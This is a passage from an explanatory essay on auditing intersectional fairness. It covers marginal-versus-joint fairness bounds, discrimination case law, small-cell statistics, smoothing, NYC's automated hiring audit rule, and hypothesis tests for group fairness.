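In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau look for conditions under which the marginal rates are enough. They measure gaps by the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, as differential fairness does. Their main result is that the joint gap is at most the sum of the gaps for each attribute if the attributes are independent of one another both in the whole population and among people who receive the same prediction.

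The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For a cell that combines race r and gender g,

P(hired | r, g) = P(hired) × P(r, g | hired) / P(r, g).

If race and gender are independent both among all applicants and among those hired, each joint probability is a product, and the formula becomes

P(hired | r, g) = P(hired) × [P(hired | r) / P(hired)] × [P(hired | g) / P(hired)].

Each attribute multiplies the hiring rate by its own factor. The cell with the highest rate has the highest factor for each attribute, and the cell with the lowest rate has the lowest factors. The ratio between these two rates is therefore the ratio for race times the ratio for gender, so the logarithms of the ratios add.

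Suppose the four cells are equal in size and have these hiring rates:

| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| White | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Black and white | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |

Women are a third of those hired, Black people are a third, and Black women are a ninth, so race and gender are independent among the hires. The firm hires men twice as often as women, white applicants twice as often as Black applicants, and white men four times as often as Black women.

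This is an upper limit on the joint gap, but the gap can still be large. If two independent attributes each just pass the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.8, the ratio for the combination can be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which fails. With ten such attributes it can be as low as 0.11.

Fairness on each attribute doesn't guarantee fairness for combinations, even when the attributes are independent in the whole population. Molina and Loiseau give a less extreme checkerboard with four equal groups, where 75% of white women and Black men are hired but only 25% of white men and Black women. Race and gender are independent among the applicants, and the hiring rate is 50% for each race and each gender, so the single-attribute gaps add up to zero. The theorem doesn't apply because race and gender are related among the people hired, three quarters of whom are white women or Black men.

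For a yes-or-no decision, the full conditions allow at most one attribute to be related to the decision, so the joint gap equals the gap for that attribute. Suppose women and Black applicants are both underrepresented among the hires, and so overrepresented among the rejected. If race and gender were independent within each of these pools, combining the pools would create a link between being Black and being a woman, which violates the requirement that race and gender also be independent in the whole population. The version that considers only hires, as in the example above, is more useful because it requires nothing of the rejected applicants. Molina and Loiseau include this variant in an appendix.

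Testing the condition also requires data on combinations. To check whether race and gender are independent among the hires, an auditor has to count the Black women who were hired. With two attributes, the auditor could use that count to calculate Black women's hiring rate directly.

With many attributes, Molina and Loiseau replace exact independence with a measure of how far the attributes are from it. Total correlation adds up the uncertainty about each attribute separately, measured by its entropy H, and subtracts the uncertainty about the full combination:

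C(A) = H(A₁) + … + H(A_d) − H(A).

It is zero exactly when the attributes are independent. It is also the average, over everyone in the population, of

L = ln[P(a) / (P(a₁) × … × P(a_d))],

which compares how common a person's cell is with how common it would be under independence. Let σ be the standard deviation of L in the population, and σ_y the standard deviation of the matching quantity calculated among people with the same prediction. Both are zero if the two independence conditions hold.

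Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity can be far from its average. Molina and Loiseau use it to show that, for all but a share δ of randomly chosen pairs of people with the same prediction, the gap between their cells is at most

(sum of the single-attribute gaps) + 2√2 × s / √δ, where s = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2).

The sum is calculated separately for each outcome, and the bound uses the largest sum. A second version of the bound also includes the difference between the total correlation in the population and its average among people with the same prediction.

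The bound can be very loose. In the softer checkerboard, the sum of the single-attribute gaps is 0, σ is 0, and σ_y is about 0.476. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 4.25, which allows one cell's rate to be up to about 70 times another's, while the actual ratio is 3.

Molina and Loiseau tested the method on predictions of poverty from the 1990 US census, using 12 sets of eight protected attributes. On average, the sum of the single-attribute gaps was reasonably close to the true joint gap, but they admit that the guaranteed bounds were "not very effective". The sum is only an estimate and can fail completely. When they generated random populations with ten attributes, the sum was close to zero because each marginal rate was averaged over 512 cells and came out near 50%.

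They also suggest merging closely related attributes. If an auditor treats race and gender as one attribute with four values, any checkerboard pattern between them shows up as an ordinary gap, and only the remaining attributes need to be independent of the merged one. Merging all the attributes gives the exact joint gap but requires enough data on every combination.

### The same inference in court

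In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the layoffs case that Crenshaw criticized, a federal district court in Missouri refused to consider race and sex together. It rejected the sex claim because the company had hired white women.

This reasoning has two flaws as an inference about hiring rates. Hiring some women shows only that the rate for women was above zero, not that it matched the rate for men. Even if the two rates had been equal, the rate for Black women could still have been zero.

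The court also worried about how many protected groups there would be if they were "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", as Stewart quotes it. This is a reasonable concern with ten attributes, but race and sex give only a few groups. In 1980, the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*. It held that discrimination against Black women can exist even if an employer doesn't discriminate against Black men or white women.

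The EU's Court of Justice made a similar inference in 2016. David Parris had been a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, whose pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the employee had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. According to *Intersectional discrimination and EU law* (Howard, 2024), Parris had been with his partner for over 30 years and entered a civil partnership in Britain in 2009, at 63. Ireland didn't recognize such partnerships until 2011. FLAC, an Irish legal rights organization, reports that the court's adviser, Advocate General Kokott, concluded that the rule put gay employees at a particular disadvantage, especially those born before 1951, who had turned 60 before Irish law recognized their partnerships.

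The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because the rule also excluded heterosexual employees who married after 60. It found no unlawful discrimination by age, because EU law lets pension schemes set age limits. It then held that the two grounds together couldn't amount to discrimination if neither did so alone.

In Parris's case, no other group's advantage hid the disadvantage of older gay employees, so it isn't a checkerboard. Suppose half of a college's 1,000 employees were born before 1951, and 25 people in each half are gay. If only the older gay employees had no chance to qualify, 50% of gay employees could have qualified, compared with 100% of heterosexual employees. By age, 95% of older employees could have qualified, compared with 100% of younger ones. Both single-attribute comparisons show a gap, though the gap for age is much smaller.

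The pension scheme was cleared on each attribute for a separate legal reason, and neither reason covers the combination. A scheme may have good reasons for an age limit, but those reasons don't explain why heterosexual employees had decades to meet it while older gay employees had no time to do so. Kokott thought the rule discriminated on each attribute separately as well as on the two combined.

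Howard argues that the court should revisit the decision, partly because EU law has changed. A 2023 directive on pay transparency explicitly recognizes intersectional discrimination, but defines it as discrimination based on sex and at least one other ground. Parris's claim combined age and sexual orientation, so it would fall outside that definition.

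## What happens when the rates are estimated from limited data

The averaging proof works for any fixed table of counts, including one that an auditor compiles from a sample. Foulds and colleagues call the version that uses raw frequencies empirical differential fairness. If k of the n sampled people in a cell receive an outcome, the estimated rate is k/n. The estimate of ε is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two cells' estimated rates. As long as the auditor counts every nonempty cell, dropping an attribute never raises this estimate.

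A sample is only evidence of how a system treats people in general, and small cells provide very little evidence. Auditors therefore smooth the rates, leave out tiny cells, or test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. With any of these methods, every cell can pass while a marginal group fails.

### Small cells exaggerate gaps

In the census data that Foulds and colleagues use, the median cell has 14,719 people when gender is the only attribute, but 172 when the attributes are gender, nationality and race. Suppose a firm's true hiring rate for a cell is 20%. If only five members apply, the chance that the firm hires none of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If that happens and the firm hires someone from another cell, the estimated ε is infinite, even though zero hires out of five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 45%.

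Even without zeros, the largest measured gap grows as the cells shrink. Suppose 10,240 people apply to a firm that gives each of them a 50% chance, whatever their group. The true gap is zero, but chance alone produces these gaps between the highest and lowest measured rates:

| Groups | Members of each | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5,120 | 0.8 points |
| 4 cells | 2,560 | 2 points |
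| 32 cells | 320 | 12 points |
| 1,024 cells | 10 | 93 points |

Himmelreich and colleagues cite Lum, Zhang and Bower, who found that fairness metrics exaggerate gaps for this reason. Inheritance still holds, but with ten attributes, a firm that treats everyone alike would fail almost any joint limit, so the auditor would rarely have a joint guarantee to draw conclusions from.

### Smoothing

The usual remedy for zeros is to add imaginary people to each cell. Smoothed empirical differential fairness adds α of them, called a pseudo-count, for each outcome. With two outcomes, a cell with k hires among n people then has an estimated rate of (k + α)/(n + 2α). If α is 1, a cell with no hires among five people has an estimated rate of 1/7, or about 14%.

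This can break inheritance. Suppose there are two cells of women and two cells of men, each with two applicants, and α is 1:

| | Hired | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each cell of women | 0 of 2 | 1/4 |
| Each cell of men | 2 of 2 | 3/4 |
| All women | 0 of 4 | 1/6 |
| All men | 4 of 4 | 5/6 |

The largest ratio between rates is 3 among the cells but 5 between women and men, so ε rises from 1.10 to 1.61 when the auditor drops the other attribute. The pseudo-counts shift every rate toward 50%, and they shift the rate for a cell of two people more than the rate for a group of four.

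The auditor can fix this by adding up the pseudo-counts of the cells being merged. Women then have two imaginary hires and two imaginary rejections, which gives a rate of (0 + 2)/(4 + 4) = 1/4. The rate for men is 6/8, so the ratio is 3 again. The imaginary people now belong to cells just as real people do, so the smoothed rates are the raw rates in a table that includes both, and the theorem applies to that table.

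The fix works badly when there are many cells. With ten yes-or-no attributes, women are split into 512 cells, so the fix adds 512 imaginary hires and 512 imaginary rejections to their totals, and it adds the same to men's. If a firm hires 500 of 5,000 women and 1,000 of 5,000 men, the smoothed rates are 16.8% and 25.1%. The smoothed rate for men is only about 1.5 times the rate for women, although the firm hired men twice as often.

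A smaller α distorts large groups less, but the results for small groups depend heavily on which α is chosen. In the example with two people per cell, an α of 0.1 gives a ratio of 21 among the cells instead of 3. Molina and Loiseau warn in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that α almost entirely determines the result when every cell has few records. They add that a cell with no records gets a uniform estimate, here 50%, so it never affects the largest gap. An auditor therefore won't find out if the system treats that cell worst.

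### Leaving out small cells

Many auditors simply leave out cells with few members. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women. One cell of women makes up 40% of all applicants, and the firm hires half of its members. Ten other cells of women make up 1% each, and the firm hires none of them. It also hires half of the men in every cell. If the auditor leaves out the ten small cells, every remaining cell has a rate of 50% and the gap is zero. But the rate for all women is

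(0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0) / 0.50 = 0.40,

which is 10 points below the rate for men.

An auditor who knows what share of a marginal group is in the omitted cells can still bound the group's rate. If that share is q, and the rates of the group's other cells lie between L and U, the group's rate lies between (1 − q)L and (1 − q)U + q. Here q is 0.2, so the rate for women must be between 40% and 60%.

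The auditor could also merge the ten cells into one cell of "other women", with 10% of applicants and a rate of zero. The gap among the cells would be 50 points, and the gap between women and men could again be no larger than that. This works only for marginal groups that contain the whole merged cell. Foulds and colleagues merged Native Americans with "other" in the census data because both categories had few records. A guarantee for the merged cells carries over to that combined category, but not to Native Americans, who are only part of it.

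### What New York City requires

New York City's rule for automated hiring tools, which implements Local Law 144 of 2021, allows an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The rule appears in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which still links to it on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

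The rule's impact ratios, the ratios of selection rates described earlier, cover the two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and their 14 combinations. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median.

An auditor may leave a category with less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but must explain why and still publish the category's selection rate and number of applicants, so anyone can calculate the missing ratio. In the rule's first worked example, the only combination with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. They are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could exclude them. Excluding them would lose little information, because selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

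The cutoff would make more sense as a number of people than as a share of the data. In the rule's second example, four Pacific Islander women are 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor must include them. A summary of the rule on the legal site JD Supra includes a warning about ratios based on such small samples. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could exclude a category with 1,900 members, even though that is enough to estimate its rate to within about 2 percentage points.

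The separate comparison of women and men keeps women from small cells in the audit, but people with missing data are still left out. The calculations in the first example exclude 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, so a woman who states her sex but not her race doesn't count toward the rate for women. The auditor has to report the number of people left out for this reason, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, forbids filling the gaps with inferred data.

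The first example also gives the wrong selection rate for Hispanic applicants, 204 of 408, or 50%. The tool selected 90 of 205 Hispanic men (43.9%) and 82 of 190 Hispanic women (43.2%), so the combined rate must fall between those two. These counts give a rate of 43.5% and an impact ratio of about 0.84, instead of the 0.97 in the table.

The law does not require employers to act on a poor result, and DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance. The state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may become stricter, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money and staff, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The rule takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 report,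 so the city may have to write its own if the EEOC ends that report, as it has proposed.

### Tests that find nothing

Suppose an auditor compares women with men in each of four racial groups. In every group, the firm hired 8 of 20 women and 12 of 20 men. If the true rates were equal, a gap of at least 20 percentage points would occur by chance about 21% of the time, so none of the four gaps is significant at the usual 5% level. Across all four groups combined, the firm hired 32 of 80 women and 48 of 80 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the combined gap is significant.

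Even when tests on the cells detect no unfairness, a test on a single attribute or a subset of attributes may therefore still detect it. The tests on the cells did not show that the gaps were small, because the 95% confidence interval for each gap runs from 10 points in favor of women to 50 points in favor of men.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* describes a method for testing fairness in groups of any size. The auditor counts the favorable and unfavorable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a standard large-sample test of whether the two rates of favorable decisions differ. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian calculation, which updates a prior belief about the rates with the data.

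The method also shows which groups are too small to test. If a system rejects half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the auditor can call it disadvantaged. If the system rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected. The paper says smaller groups fall in the "no-power" zone.

Suppose a bank approves 10% of its applicants but none of the 300 women who apply, and the women are split evenly into ten cells of 30. The method can't flag any of these cells because they are too small. But if each woman had a 10% chance of approval, the probability that all 300 would be rejected would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

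The method prevents false alarms. For one small group in the COMPAS data on reoffending, the measured gap exceeded a fixed 10-point threshold in about half of 20 random splits of the data, but the test found no violation in any of them. For a large group in the census data, the test detected a gap that was below the threshold. With enough data, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so detecting a gap doesn't show that it matters. An auditor enforcing a limit needs to know how large the gap could be, not just whether it is zero.

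### The optimist's and the pessimist's tests

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that differ in who bears the burden of proof. Both ask whether a model reaches some minimum accuracy c for every group. If the measured accuracy in a group of n people is m, the confidence limits are

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

The optimist presumes that the model is fair unless some group's upper limit is below c, while the pessimist presumes that it is unfair unless every group's lower limit is above c.

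If a group passes whenever the upper confidence limit on its accuracy is at least c, every cell can pass while a larger group made up of those cells fails. Suppose c is 70%, and women fall into four cells of 50, with the model right about 30 women in each. The upper limit for each cell is 71%, so every cell passes. Accuracy for all 200 women is also 60%, but the larger sample lowers the upper limit to 66%, so women as a whole fail.

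If the cell of women with the lowest accuracy passes the pessimist's test, women as a whole pass too. They are at least as numerous as that cell, and the model is at least as accurate for them, both of which make the test easier to pass. For example, if the model is right about 41 of 50 women in each cell, the lower limit on accuracy is 73% for each cell and 78% for all women.

The pessimist also doesn't need to adjust for the number of groups, because a model that falls short for one cell can pass only if that cell passes its own test by luck, which happens at most about 5% of the time. The optimist does need to adjust. If 1,024 cells all had a true accuracy of exactly 70%, the optimist would get about 51 false alarms.

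The formula is unreliable for very small cells. If a model is right about all five members of a cell, m(1 − m) is zero, so both limits are 100%, including the one the pessimist uses. An exact calculation gives a lower limit of only 55%. Himmelreich and colleagues present their metrics as illustrations. An auditor with small cells should use exact limits instead of this formula.

The choice of test also affects whether organizations want to collect data. Under the optimist's test, an organization can pass because it has few records on a group that its model serves badly. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage it to "look the other way". In their experiments, scores on both tests tended to rise with more data, but the extra records also went into training the models, which became more accurate. The pessimist's test rewards data collection but can require many records.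 If a model is 75% accurate for a cell, the auditor needs about 200 members of that cell to certify that the accuracy is above 70%.

### Confidence about all the cells at once

The pessimist's test covers a minimum level, but to limit the gap between groups, an auditor needs confidence intervals that are all correct at the same time. If the auditor is 95% confident that every cell's true rate lies between L and U, they can be at least 95% confident that every marginal rate does too, because the claim about marginal groups is true whenever the claim about cells is. The auditor doesn't need to adjust further for the number of marginal groups or know how large the cells are in the population.

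Separate 95% intervals for each cell do not give 95% confidence that all of them are correct. With eight independent cells, the chance that all eight intervals are correct is about 66% (0.95⁸). A simple correction divides the 5% risk of error among the cells, which makes each interval wider.

With 20 applicants in each of the eight cells, the corrected intervals run from about 10% to 70% for the women's cells and from 30% to 90% for the men's. The auditor can conclude that no two cells differ by more than 80 points, so the overall rates for women and men don't either. That limit is valid, but comparing the 80 women directly with the 80 men is far more informative, giving an interval of 5 to 35 points for the gap.

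### Borrowing information from other cells

Foulds and colleagues use statistical models to improve estimates for small cells. How a system treats women in general is some evidence of how it treats Black women. In their hierarchical model, each attribute raises or lowers the log-odds of an outcome, ln(p/(1 − p)), and these effects add up to a prediction for each cell. A cell's estimate can depart from this prediction if there is enough data to justify it, so estimates for large cells mostly reflect their own records, while those for small cells stay close to the prediction.

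The estimates were scored on new records with a loss that penalizes confident mistakes. With a tenth of the census training data, the average loss per cell was 0.458 for raw frequencies and 0.438 for the hierarchical model. With all of the training data, the figures were 0.437 and 0.432. On COMPAS, the model's advantage was smaller still.

A Bayesian model produces many simulated sets of cell rates, each consistent with the data. If the auditor averages the cell rates within each set to get the rates for women and men, the theorem holds in every set. So if ε is at most 0.5 for the cells in 95% of the sets, it is at most 0.5 for gender in at least 95% of them. A separate model for gender alone would lose this guarantee. The Bayesian part of the size-adaptive test also lacks it, because by default the test adds one pseudo-count per outcome to each group it examines, whether the group is a single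 cell or all women.

Borrowing information can also hide the harms that an audit of combinations is meant to find. In the checkerboard example, where the firm hires all Black women and white men but nobody else, neither race nor gender has an effect on its own, so the model's prediction is 50% for every cell. With few records, its estimates would stay closer to 50% than the true rates are. They would also understate a disadvantage that only Black women face.

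### Whether a guarantee that nobody can verify is worth having

Suppose an auditor wants to establish, with 95% confidence, that no two groups' hiring rates differ by more than 10 points. Even if every measured rate is exactly 50%, the auditor needs about 1,000 records in total to compare women and men, 2,500 for four equally sized combinations of attributes, and 1.7 million for 1,024 equally sized combinations. Few employers have 1.7 million applicants, and an auditor who can't establish fairness for every combination can't use it to infer fairness for women as a whole.

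Some joint guarantees don't depend on outcome data. If a school fills its places by a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance, the admission rates are equal by design for every cell, including cells with one member or none. An auditor can check how the school runs the lottery instead of counting who gets in. A model that predicts job performance from a résumé is much harder to check this way, because nobody can work out its hiring rates from the procedure alone.

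A joint guarantee can also be useful as a duty. A firm that promises to treat all combinations of attributes alike breaks that promise if it rejects every older Black woman, even if proving this takes ten years of records. The promise gives those women grounds to complain and gives the firm a reason to keep the data. But an auditor shouldn't certify that the firm has kept its promise just because the data are too sparse to show a violation.

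An auditor can check large marginal groups directly as well as the cells. With ten yes-or-no attributes, adding the 200 groups that share one or two values to the 1,024 cells widens the simultaneous confidence intervals by only about 1%. The marginal checks don't rely on smoothing or omitting small cells, and they can detect a disadvantage spread thinly over many cells. They can't replace the cell checks, as the checkerboard shows. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results, because picking out the most striking gaps afterward makes the stated confidence level wrong.
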